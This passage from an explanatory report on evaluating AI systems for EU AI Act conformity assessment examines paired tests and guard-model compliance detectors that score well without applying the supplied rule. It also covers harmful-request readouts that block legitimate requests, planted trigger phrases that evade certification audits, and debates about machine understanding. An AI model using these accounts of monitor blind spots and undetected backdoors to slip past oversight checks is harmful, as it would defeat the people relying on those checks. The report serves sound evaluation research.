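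Li and colleagues had planned to drop questions that raters found unnatural, but their original threshold would have excluded every question that met the other criteria, so they lowered it. They also dropped several scenarios whose right answer was open to dispute. One made the doubtful assumption that household bleach is unsuitable for a swimming pool, and another that jewellers don't replace watch batteries.

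A small edit can make a CV implausible. If the company replaces "certified forklift operator" with "certified welder" in the CV of someone who has spent ten years in a warehouse, the result looks like a mistake, and a careful tool might reasonably give a less confident answer. Rewriting the ten years as well would make the CV coherent, but the two versions would then differ in dozens of places. Changing the job requirement instead leaves the CV untouched and takes little work. With 200 CVs, two requirements for each and three minutes to settle each right answer, a recruiter would need about 20 hours.

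### When the pairs end up in the training data

A paired test loses much of its value once the developer trains on it. If the company added its 400 combinations to the training data, the tool could get them all right from memory. Leaking only one member of a pair can instead lower the score. If the training data contain the welder's CV with the welding requirement and the test contains the same CV with the forklift requirement, a tool that has memorised "this CV meets" will get the test case wrong. Dong and colleagues had to guard against this when they trained their word-based classifier. If the same tool had appeared in both the training and test questions, the classifier would have learned to link its name to the wrong answer and scored below chance for a reason unrelated to the test's quality.

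Researchers openly reuse published pairs as training material. *CORE* (2022), a method for generating such pairs automatically, trains one of its components on Kaushik and colleagues' 1,700 edited reviews. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) trains classifiers on edited film reviews and evaluates them on Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets for the same collection. This is a legitimate way to build better classifiers. But a classifier trained on small edits to film reviews has already seen changes like those in the contrast sets, so its score is weaker evidence of how it handles other kinds of change.

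Dong and colleagues tested how well such practice generalizes by training four models on half of FlipAct. Accuracy on the other half, which used different tools and situations, rose by 17 to 24 points. On other tests of whether a model should act, some models improved and others got worse, and the changes were no larger than after training on shuffled answers.

Li and colleagues recorded a digital fingerprint of each batch of pairs before any model answered it, so nobody could later swap out inconvenient questions. They couldn't undo the publicity around the car wash question, which may have taught newer models to answer "drive". A model that has only learned that reply will still answer "drive" when the errand is to get a gift card.

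## How did compliance detectors score well without using the rule?

The detectors scored well mostly by recognising cases that sound like a violation, whichever rule applied. Compliance detectors check a text against a written rule, and companies increasingly use them to monitor what language models write in fields such as healthcare and finance. For an August 2026 preprint on these detectors, Sadhu and colleagues at the company Lexsi Labs ran nearly every kind of test described so far on the same systems, so the results can be compared.

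In one of the paper's examples, the rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company kept it for 400. A detector correctly flags the violation, but it also flags the same case when an unrelated rule replaces this one or when there is no rule. The paper's term for this is rule blindness.

### How the detectors work

Many of the detectors are guard models, which are language models trained on labelled examples to flag unacceptable text. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard check for a fixed list of harms and never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard (LPG) receives a list of rules along with the case and outputs any rule it classifies as broken.

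The authors also built a detector of their own, a readout from a language model's activations. They run compliant and violating texts through the model, record the activations at the end of each text, and average them for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and the score of a new case $x$ measures how far its activations $a(x)$ lie along it:

$$s(x) = a(x) \cdot \frac{\bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-} \rVert}.$$

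Here $\bar{a}^{+}$ is the average for compliant texts and $\bar{a}^{-}$ is the average for violating ones, so a high score means that the case resembles the compliant examples. The main experiments use Llama-3.2-1B, a small model.

### The scores a developer would publish

The main dataset, OmniCompliance, covers 20 domains, including the GDPR, the EU AI Act and the policies of online platforms. The readout was fitted on 40% of each domain's examples, its model layer and threshold were chosen on another 40%, and it was tested on the remaining 20%. Its mean AUROC was 0.952, compared with 0.943 for LPG, 0.908 for Qwen3Guard and 0.749 for the smallest Llama Guard 3, although the guards were given no training examples from these domains.

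The 0.952 looks less impressive because random directions put through the same procedure, including the choice of the best of 17 layers, averaged 0.714 instead of 0.5. Even a random direction tends to separate the two groups a little at some layer, and the procedure selects that layer.

The cross-dataset test covered eleven collections, four on compliance and seven on harmful content, with each left out in turn. The readout's mean AUROC fell to 0.728, exactly the same as a word-count model's. But the readout scored much higher than the word-count model on OmniCompliance (0.783 against 0.523) and much lower on a set of legal questions (0.549 against 0.865).

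Withholding one collection still left related ones in the training data. The readout averaged 0.552 on the seven collections on harmful content when all seven were withheld, and 0.476 on the four on compliance when all four were withheld. Whatever the readout had learned was largely specific to one family of data.

### Benchmarks that word counts can solve

The paper then tests whether seven public compliance benchmarks can reveal the use of a rule at all, by comparing the readout with the best word-count model on each. The table gives the AUROC of both.

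| Benchmark | Material | Word counts | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | Conversations and user-written rules | 0.982 | 0.784 |
| AIReg-Bench | Technical documentation and the AI Act | 0.957 | 0.943 |
| SafePyramid | Conversations and written rules | above 0.90 | 0.871 |
| OmniCompliance | Regulatory cases | 0.896 | 0.952 |
| CompliBench | An assistant's replies and its guidelines | 0.879 | 0.700 |
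| FlexBench | Responses with moderation labels | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check | 0.574 | 0.628 |

They concluded that the first four benchmarks can't test whether a detector uses the rule, called CompliBench borderline, and accepted IFEval and FlexBench. The readout did poorly on both accepted benchmarks. It didn't beat a simple count of formal features in any of IFEval's seven categories, and its lead on FlexBench could be due to chance.

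*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to conformity assessment. It contains 120 excerpts of technical documentation that a language model wrote for fictional high-risk systems, including some for hiring. Each excerpt deals with one article of the AI Act, such as Article 10 on data or Article 15 on accuracy. The model wrote each excerpt from a profile describing whether and how the system should breach the article. Three legal experts then rated how likely each excerpt was to comply, on a scale from 1 to 5.

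Marino and colleagues also asked ten language models for ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 excerpts, which suggests that a language model could help assess a technical file. But the word-count model scored 0.957 from the documentation alone, without the article. Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to the style of the excerpts, since the model that wrote them had the intended verdict beforehand. Having experts label the excerpts doesn't remove such cues from the text.

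The word-count model's result doesn't show that Gemini relied on style, because that model had learned from labelled excerpts and Gemini got no such training. But it does mean that agreement with the experts on these excerpts can't establish that Gemini applied the article. The experts' own agreement was moderate (0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect), which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions.

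Two other results in the table need qualifying. The 0.982 on DynaBench came from training and testing on different parts of the benchmark's test set. Word counts learned from its separate training set did little better than chance on the test set, so the cues are specific to the test set. On SafePyramid, the word-count model read only the rules, not the conversations, although the paper describes all four benchmarks as solvable without the rule. Some rules there are paired with violations more often than others. Using that pattern is still a shortcut, but it relies on the rule's text.

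### Removing the outcome, then the rule

Many OmniCompliance cases describe the outcome, such as "fined EUR 725,000 for privacy violations", which reveals the correct answer. Removing the outcome from every text and refitting the readout lowered the mean AUROC only from 0.968 to 0.952, so the readout can score well without detecting the fine.

The result is less reassuring than it seems, because the rest of each case still contained many cues. A readout fitted only to tell positive film reviews from negative ones averaged 0.914 on these cases, so detecting a negative tone is nearly enough.

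The pass mark, set in advance, required the readout to beat the best of several simple baselines significantly in at least 12 of the 20 domains. It did so in 11. An earlier calculation had given 13, but it mistakenly left out the film-review readout and passed one domain because of a rounding error.

Next they altered the rule and refitted the readout. The mean AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule in the text. It was 0.955 with no rule, with another rule from the same domain and with a rule from a different domain. None of the 20 domains showed a significant drop. Removing the scenario but keeping the rule cut the score to 0.563. The score for word counts rose from 0.896 to 0.931 without the rule.

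The experiment gave similar results on four larger models, though two of them had small but significant drops in 2 of the 20 domains. Because the readout was refitted each time, the result is stronger evidence about the data than about the readout. These cases can be answered without the rule, so a detector that could apply a rule would gain nothing by doing so.

### A guard that cites the right clause

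LPG is the most interesting detector in the study because its developers had this problem in mind. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took unsafe conversations and deleted from the rule list only the rule that each one broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to apply supplied rules, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B switched in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step. Li, Zhao and Xiao designed LPG to get the benefit of such reasoning with less computation, by doing it in ten internal steps that are never written out as text.

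Sadhu and colleagues ran the same experiment on LPG, with 200 cases that each broke a rule. LPG flagged 182 of them. When the researchers deleted the broken rule from those 182 cases, LPG switched to "safe" in 44.5% of them. From this figure alone, a reader might conclude that LPG uses the rule about half the time.

They then replaced the rule, instead of deleting it, with one that permits the same conduct. For example, one rule lets a bank run simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. A retail account with $2,500 breaks this rule. The replacement swaps the two limits, so the same account now complies. LPG switched to "safe" in only 13 of 182 cases (7.1%). Reordering the rules changed about the same share of verdicts (7.5%), so even those 13 switches may not reflect the new rule.

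LPG still identified the position of the broken rule correctly in 91% to 95% of cases. But it can find the clause on bank accounts by its topic, without comparing the balance with the limit, so a correct citation doesn't show that it applied the clause, though an employer would probably take it as proof.

LPG scored much higher on DynaBench with no rule (AUROC 0.913) than with the correct rule (0.681) or a rule for an unrelated case (0.687). Sadhu and colleagues think the text of the rules mostly pushed useful parts of the conversation out of LPG's limited context window.

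### Two rules and two cases

The crossed benchmark has 200 groups of four cases across eight regulatory domains. The bank example becomes one of these groups if the tester adds an institutional account, also with $2,500.

| Account with $2,500 | Limits: retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | Limits: retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | violation | compliant |
| Institutional | compliant | violation |

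Neither the rule nor the account alone predicts the answer, as with the two requirements and two CVs. Word-count models scored an AUROC of exactly 0.500, which is chance. A program computes the verdicts by comparing numbers, so the labels are not open to dispute.

| Detector | AUROC | All four cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | 6.25% |
| Readout fitted on OmniCompliance, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
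| Best readout refitted on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| LPG | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.849 | 74.4% |

LPG got whole groups right less often than a guesser would, as one would expect of a detector that ignores the rule.

Llama-3.1-8B did much better when it reasoned step by step than when it was simply asked to judge each case. Given the same rule and account, it went from guessing to getting about three-quarters of the groups right (74.4%, with a 95% interval of 58.9% to 85.4%). The test used one prompt and a sample of only 40 groups, one of which apparently dropped out, since 74.4% fits 29 out of 39. The result is good evidence that the cases are solvable, and it agrees with Qwen3-4B's improvement from 64% to 82%. It doesn't show that reasoning in words is necessary, or that the written reasoning produced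 the verdict.

### What each test would have shown alone

Suppose an assessor had only one of these results. The conclusion would depend heavily on which one.

| Test | Result | Likely conclusion from this result alone |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Readout's AUROC 0.952 | The readout detects violations very well |
| Leave-one-dataset-out test | Readout's AUROC 0.728 | Some of its ability carries over to new data |
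| Surface-only baseline | Word counts match the 0.728 | Simple cues could explain the cross-dataset score |
| Outcome removed | Readout falls from 0.968 to 0.952 | The readout doesn't rely on a stated verdict |
| Rule removed, readout refitted | Readout stays at about 0.95 | These cases don't require the rule |
| Broken rule removed from LPG's list | 44.5% of verdicts change | LPG uses the rule in part |
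| Broken rule replaced with a permissive one | 7.1% of verdicts change | LPG's verdict hardly depends on what the rule says |
| Crossed benchmark | Readout and LPG near 0.5 | Neither combines the rule with the case |

Neither the held-out nor the cross-dataset accuracy would have led the assessor to suspect that the detectors scored well without using the rule. The surface-only baseline would have raised that suspicion with little extra work, but could not have confirmed it.

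### How far the evidence goes

The study's broadest claim, that every guard and readout it tested is blind to the rule, needs qualification. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard never receive the rule, so they could not have followed it, as the study acknowledges. For guards built to apply a supplied rule, the evidence comes mainly from LPG, a model with 4 billion parameters. The study did not run the crossed benchmark on DynaGuard.

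The tests of the readout also rely mainly on a model with 1 billion parameters. Larger models did slightly better on the crossed cases after refitting, up to the 0.670 in the table, but none of the models tested there had more than 8 billion parameters. The readout takes its activations from the end of the text, after the case. When the rule came last instead, the readout's AUROC on OmniCompliance fell to 0.668, so it depends unusually heavily on where in the text its activations are taken.

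A detector might fail the crossed benchmark because it can't compare numbers, even if it uses the rule. An earlier test by the same authors weakens this explanation for the readout. Each of 208 real scenarios was paired with one rule that permits the conduct and one that forbids it. A detector could pass by telling permissive rules from strict ones, without comparing numbers, yet the readout scored 0.502. Readouts trained on these pairs scored up to 0.887, so the activations contained information about the rule that the original readout hadn't used.

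Sadhu and colleagues have a stake in the results, since they compare their own readout with other developers' guards. But they report that the readout missed their pass mark, and most of their findings count against it as much as against the guards. The preprint is recent, and no independent team appears to have repeated the crossed benchmark.

### A similar gap in detectors of harmful requests

The closest independent evidence comes from *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), a July preprint on readouts that detect harmful requests to language models. Schwarz built readouts from five models in much the same way, taking the difference between average activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. On other requests from broad collections, the readouts reached an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999.

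Schwarz then tested the readouts on 70 pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, one request might be about spreading malicious software and the other about analysing it after an attack. The AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. With their thresholds unchanged, the readouts caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. They had blocked at most 1.2% of a separate set of 250 harmless requests, so a developer who checked only that set would have expected few false alarms.

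The harmful request got the higher score in 83% to 93% of pairs. The readouts therefore responded to the difference between the requests, but the topic raised both scores above the threshold. This failure is milder than the one on the crossed benchmark, where the readouts could hardly rank the cases. Resetting the threshold using some of the pairs still left an average error of 23% to 33% on the others.

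Word-count models dropped even further, from 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad collections to 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs. Three of the five readouts met all the criteria Schwarz had set in advance for this kind of failure, and two gave mixed results. Schwarz calls the compliance study "convergent evidence rather than a direct replication", which seems right because these readouts had no written rule to apply. The pairs also have weaknesses. Language models wrote them, Schwarz alone labelled them, and an automated check found the same style of request in only 72% of them.

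Training on matched cases helped a good deal. Schwarz trained classifiers on the activations of three of the models for some of the pairs, and they scored 0.980 to 0.995 on the other pairs. But classifiers trained the same way on word counts reached 0.955, so the pairs still contained surface cues.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, applied the same idea to guards in September. Their training data include cases in which only the rule changes and others in which only the conduct does. The 4-billion-parameter version of AdaGuard was right on 89.3% of their 1,000 test cases, compared with 67.3% and 64.1% for DynaGuard's two versions. On DynaBench, which DynaGuard's developers created, AdaGuard scored 71.8% and the larger DynaGuard 80.1%, so each guard did better than the other on its own developers' benchmark. AdaGuard may well follow rules better than LPG does, but these figures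 are for single cases instead of pairs, so they can't confirm it.

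## If a system is accurate wherever it is used, does it matter why?

Why a system is accurate matters much less if it really is accurate wherever it is used, but that is hard to know in advance. Suppose the company behind the recruitment tool accepts the evidence on compliance detectors but replies that its customers pay for correct verdicts, not understanding. On this performance view, nobody needs to know how the tool reaches its answers if it is accurate wherever agencies use it.

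### The case for judging by performance

The AI Act regulates a system's fitness for its intended purpose, and its accuracy rules don't prescribe how the system reaches its answers. An agency that buys a sorting tool wants to separate qualified applicants from the rest. A tool that sorts 99 out of 100 correctly by an unknown method serves applicants better than one that compares every certificate with the requirement but misreads every tenth scan. If an assessor insisted on the second tool, a larger number of qualified applicants would miss out on jobs.

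Doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because of a theory about how the disease returns, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave vitamin supplements to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because lung cancer and death were more common among them than in the comparison group.

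The comparison with medicine is a strong argument against demanding a mechanism, but it doesn't support relying on a held-out score. A randomised trial compares patients who get the drug with otherwise similar patients who don't, so it shows that the drug makes the difference, even if nobody knows how. Paired controls provide this kind of comparison and a held-out score doesn't, so an assessor who took drug approval as a model could reasonably ask for paired controls without looking inside the tool.

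The performance view is strongest when a cue never fails. Suppose every training body has to print "certified" on its certificates, every applicant copies the certificate's wording into their CV, and each agency only gets applications from people in the trade it is hiring for. The shortcut tool and a tool that compares certificates would then give the same verdict on each applicant, so nobody would be worse off with the shortcut.

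Its defenders can also object that "understanding" is too vague to certify, since a provider and an authority could mean different things by it. This report uses the word to mean that the answer depends on the named content in the right way, which a tester can check. A defender could reply that the certificate should then state that dependence and leave out the word "understanding", which seems fair, since the tests can all be run without the word.

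### Situations in which the cue stops working

*The requirement changes but the cue stays.* In the earlier example, the shortcut tool got 950 of 1,000 applicants right. Suppose the employer now accepts only certificates from the past five years, and 150 of the previously qualified applicants whose CVs contain "certified" have older ones. The tool still outputs "meets" for all 150, so its accuracy falls to 80%. A tool that uses the requirement would need only the revised text, while the shortcut tool would need new verdicts from recruiters and more training.

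The company could promise to retest after every change. That may be enough for a system that detects a disease, since the definition of a disease rarely changes. But in recruitment the requirement changes with every vacancy, and in compliance checking a regulator can change a limit overnight. When Sadhu and colleagues changed the rules of the detector LPG in this way, it still gave almost all the same verdicts.

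*The cue works less well for some groups.* Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants trained abroad, where certificates say "licensed", and 30 of the tool's 50 errors involve them. Its error rate is then 30% for this group and about 2% for everyone else. Accuracy figures for each group, which the Act already requires, would show this without a test of understanding. But the provider has to know which groups to compare and have enough test cases from each. If the test includes only 20 people who trained abroad and the tool is right about 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that group runs from about 70% to 97%.

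*Future settings differ from those sampled so far.* People adapt to a system once they know how it works. If career advisers told applicants to write "certified" and 200 unqualified people who had left it out added it, the tool's accuracy would fall from 95% to 75%. The company could monitor the tool after sale, but it would detect only the errors that come to light. An agency soon notices an unqualified driver it has hired, but rarely hears about a qualified one it turned away.

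Using a system can also make its cue unreliable. A neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct in the hospitals that supplied the data, because staff usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care, it would have withheld that treatment from patients with asthma, and the predictions would have become wrong.

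Defenders of the performance view answer that the network was accurate about who dies under current care and that hospitals should use it only for that question. This is a good answer, but someone had to find out why the score was low for asthma patients to see that it didn't fit the other use.

*A person contests the decision.* This can happen even if the tool is accurate wherever it is used, unlike the previous three situations, which all make it less accurate somewhere. Suppose the tool correctly rejects a welder who applied to drive a forklift, and she asks why. The agency writes that she has no forklift certificate, which is true, but the tool rejected her because her CV didn't contain the word "certified". A second recruiter could show that the rejection was right by comparing her CV with the requirement, but that wouldn't explain why the tool rejected her.

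Human recruiters also give reasons after the fact that may not be the real ones. In medicine, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations of a black-box system can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. Blackman, reviewing the arguments on both sides, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but doesn't extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. That distinction matters for the welder too. A doctor can check a diagnosis by other means, but if no recruiter looks at her application, the tool's reason is the only reason for the decision.

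### Could enough tests ever settle the question?

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that correct behaviour alone can never show intelligence. He opposed the view, inspired by the Turing test, that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

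Block imagined a team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that a person could type in an hour. The list is finite because there are finitely many words. When a judge types a sentence, a machine looks up all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After the judge replies, it looks up the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it repeats this after each reply. The machine responds sensibly throughout, but Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence came from the programmers. Block therefore concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

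He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but once people learn his method, they stop taking his games as evidence of skill.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block worked with an estimate of $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and about 100 sentences in an hour, which gives

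$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the view he was attacking is a claim about what intelligence means, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. (He also suggested that cheaper versions might be physically possible.)

For a tester, the limits of storage matter more. Shieber (2014), in *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, derives the longest test a memorising machine could pass, given the size of its storage and how densely it can hold information. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Turing's remarks in a 1952 broadcast suggest a similar reply based on practical storage limits. So passing a long enough test would rule out memorisation in practice, although it wouldn't refute Block's claim about the concept of intelligence.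 *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes that claim, arguing that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

The recruitment tool could be a small version of Block's machine. If a form reduced each applicant to 20 yes/no facts, there would be about a million possible profiles. With 1,000 requirements, a table of every verdict would have about a billion entries, which an ordinary computer can store. A tool that looked up its answers in a correct table would pass every paired control and meet the working definition, because its verdicts would change with the requirement exactly as they should. Some people would deny that it understood anything, but no applicant would get a wrong answer because of that. Block's argument therefore counts against certifying that a tool is intelligent, but has little force against certifying that its verdicts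 depend on the requirement.

No lookup table could cover every possible free-text input, so success on new combinations of CVs and requirements is good evidence against pure memorisation. It is weaker evidence against shortcuts such as matching a shared word, which need almost no storage.

### Do exams for people measure understanding in machines?

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys a dispute among AI researchers over whether language models understand language, and the situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), the survey does not define understanding and concludes that researchers need to define different modes of it, because machines may understand differently from people. *Understanding Understanding* proposes a framework based on test questions, answers and explanations,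 but does not claim to settle the dispute.

A similar dispute arose over animal minds in the 19th century. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of behavioural tests, describes how George Romanes studied animals by imagining what he would do in their place. Lloyd Morgan replied that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain its behaviour. Comparing an AI system with a surface-only baseline follows much the same principle. Interpreting a machine's exam score as if it were a student's is closer to Romanes's method.

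*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains when correct answers are evidence of understanding. A few exam questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question reveals the mistake.

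In their notation, an interpretation $f$ of a concept labels each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \ \Rightarrow\ f = f^*.$$

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have the right concept. The same is true of a language model if the set of interpretations it can have, $\mathcal{F}_l$, is the same as the set a person can have, $\mathcal{F}_h$. If the model can have other interpretations, it may answer all the keystone questions correctly and still get the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

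The condition is stricter than necessary. A test also works for machines that make mistakes no person would make, as long as those mistakes produce wrong answers on the test. A tester who knows a machine's likely shortcuts can write questions that expose them. HANS does this for word overlap.

Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model's exam score predicts its score on similar exam questions. But the model may lack the skill that the exam is supposed to indicate.

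To measure the gap, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also classify examples, write an example that met given constraints, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to write lines that rhymed. When asked, it said that the lines didn't rhyme.

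| Task | Published potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two columns differ because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification errors so that a rate of 1 would mean guessing. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the rates look larger, and halves all three. This is a mistake for two of them, because the paper's caption applies the doubling only to classification. The published standard errors fit the caption. If 40% of about 211 generated answers were wrong, the standard error should be about 0.03, as published. If 20% were wrong and the researchers had doubled the rate, it would be nearly 0.06.

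The post's other objections are stronger. The study has no human baseline, although its theory depends on people not failing the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues judged whether people would fail them only by looking at examples. The post points out that students memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may be a poor keystone even for people. The psychology examples were 40 Reddit posts labelled by hired experts, and those labels may be open to dispute. The post still counts the results as some evidence that language models generalise badly.

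Mancoridis and colleagues tried to answer the objection that giving a correct definition is too easy a test of understanding. They ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly before it counted as passing. With this stricter requirement, performance on further examples was only modestly better.

In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, had to classify it. The incoherence score, where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, averaged 0.22. It was 0.64 for GPT-4o but only 0.03 for o3-mini, which reasons before it answers. In a further test, models wrote new questions on concepts they had got right, answered them, and graded the answers. The average score was 0.62, reported as a lower bound on the potemkin rate. That figure is also doubled, so the models' grading was wrong by the study's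 standard about 31% of the time. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on this test (0.66 against 0.46), so its greater consistency on the classification test didn't carry over.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may have quite different rates. The study gives good evidence that these models could define a concept correctly and still use it incorrectly. Because it has no human scores, it gives much weaker evidence that they fail in ways no person would.

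### Can certifying predictions replace certifying explanations?

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, argue that held-out and cross-dataset accuracy can't certify what an AI system understands. They use the term "prediction-side certificate" for any figure calculated from the inputs, the correct answers and a model's outputs on the certification data, such as accuracy, AUROC or calibration error. Their theorem is that two models can match on every such certificate but differ by any amount in how they use their inputs, and also differ in accuracy after deployment.

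The proof constructs such a pair. It adds a feature $v$ that is zero in all the certification data. One model ignores $v$ and the other gives it a large weight $W$, so their scores for a case $x$ differ by

$$s'(x) - s(x) = W\,v(x),$$

which is zero for every certification case. After deployment $v$ is sometimes 1, and the second model's answers flip. In a simulation with artificial data, both models had identical certificates, but accuracy after the change was 0.82 for one and 0.41 for the other.

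The theorem is correct, and it makes nearly the same point as the earlier table, in which Tool A and Tool B differed only in rows without test cases. The paper claims only that such pairs exist, not that real models usually contain such a feature. The theorem also doesn't refute the pure form of the performance view, because the two models would always give the same answers if $v$ stayed zero.

Their proof does not show that detecting the fault requires access to the model's internal workings, as they conclude. The certificates they consider use only the certification data. A tester who made two inputs that differed only in $v$ would see the second model's answer change, without needing to read its weights. But the tester would have to suspect $v$. If it were a secret trigger phrase, guessing it could be hopeless, and access to the model's internal workings would help.

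Their experiments on real text are less convincing than the theorem. They trained a simple classifier to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely, after planting a rare word in some of the widely forwarded training messages. Adding the word to other messages fooled the classifier in 88% of cases, compared with 28% without any planted words. Accuracy on validation data rose from 0.73 to 0.89 because the planted word made those cases easier.

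Their explanation measure, which tracks how far the feature weights have drifted from a reference, rose from 0.10 to 0.18. They cite this as a success, but elsewhere in the paper they set the certification limit at 0.20, so the compromised classifier would have passed.

The measure also has a more basic limit, since it compares a model with its own reference. If the recruitment tool relied on the word "certified" from the start, that reliance would be stable, and the tool would receive a certificate of stability while still using the shortcut.

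With a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method missed the fault entirely. After training with a planted phrase, adding the phrase to messages fooled the model almost every time, but the explanation audit used only messages without it. The paper reports this as a boundary case, with one training run for each setting. Even in the model without planted phrases, the instability of the explanations reached or exceeded the 0.20 limit at every size of training set. A certificate based on this measure could therefore reject a sound language model and miss a compromised one.

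### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

Some of these disputes are about facts, such as whether the word "certified" will stay reliable, how often employers change their requirements, and whether language models err in the same ways as people. Some of the answers will only become known after the tool is in use. An agency and an applicant who disagree about these facts could agree on a test, or at least on what would change their minds.

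Other disputes would remain even if both sides had all the facts. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 90% chance the cue will stay reliable for the next five years. The agency may accept the 10% risk that it won't because the tool saves money, while an applicant who would lose a job if the cue failed may not. Better measurement wouldn't settle which of them should bear that risk.

They may also disagree about what a certificate promises. The agency may take it to promise correct verdicts, so a tool that gave only correct verdicts would satisfy the agency completely. The welder may take it to promise that the agency judged her by the requirement it published, in which case the certificate would be false even if the tool never made a mistake. Whoever issues the certificate has to choose between these readings, because the same 95% can support the agency's without testing the welder's.

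## What evidence should support a claim of understanding in a conformity assessment?

The evidence should match the claim. A provider who claims 95% accuracy at one staffing agency needs a held-out test at that agency, while one who claims that the recruitment tool applies the employer's requirement needs a test in which the requirement changes. The AI Act doesn't state this rule, though Article 9 comes close by requiring metrics that suit the system's intended purpose. Most of the reasoning behind the rule comes from research on measurement.

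### Matching the test to the claim

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought that research from psychology, education and political science into computer science. They distinguish a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly, from the measurements used in its place. Teacher effectiveness is a construct, and many US school districts measure it by changes in students' test scores. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant in the US will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Every such measurement relies on assumptions, which Jacobs and Wallach want developers to state and test before anyone uses the numbers. The recruitment tool's held-out test uses agreement with recruiters' verdicts to measure whether the tool applies the requirement. This assumes that a tool couldn't reach the same verdicts without applying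 it.

Jacobs and Wallach divide the validity of a measurement into seven parts. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) sums up one of them, discriminant validity, as "What else is the measurement capturing?" A surface-only baseline helps to answer that question for an accuracy score, but repeating the test doesn't. Repetition reveals random errors, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats as a matter of reliability. A tool that always looks for the word "certified" makes systematic errors, which affect validity.

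In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim instead of the test. If an AI system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, that is reasonable evidence that it can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. They add that a test too narrow for a broad claim can still support a modest one, so a provider whose evidence falls short can often keep part of the claim.

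The table applies this principle to four claims. It is an illustration, and no law or standard prescribes it.

| Claim | Minimum test | Result that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate in this setting | Held-out test on new cases from that setting, used once, with checked labels | The confidence interval extends below the declared accuracy |
| Accurate in other settings | Test on data collected separately in each kind of setting the claim names | The interval extends below the declared accuracy in any of those settings |
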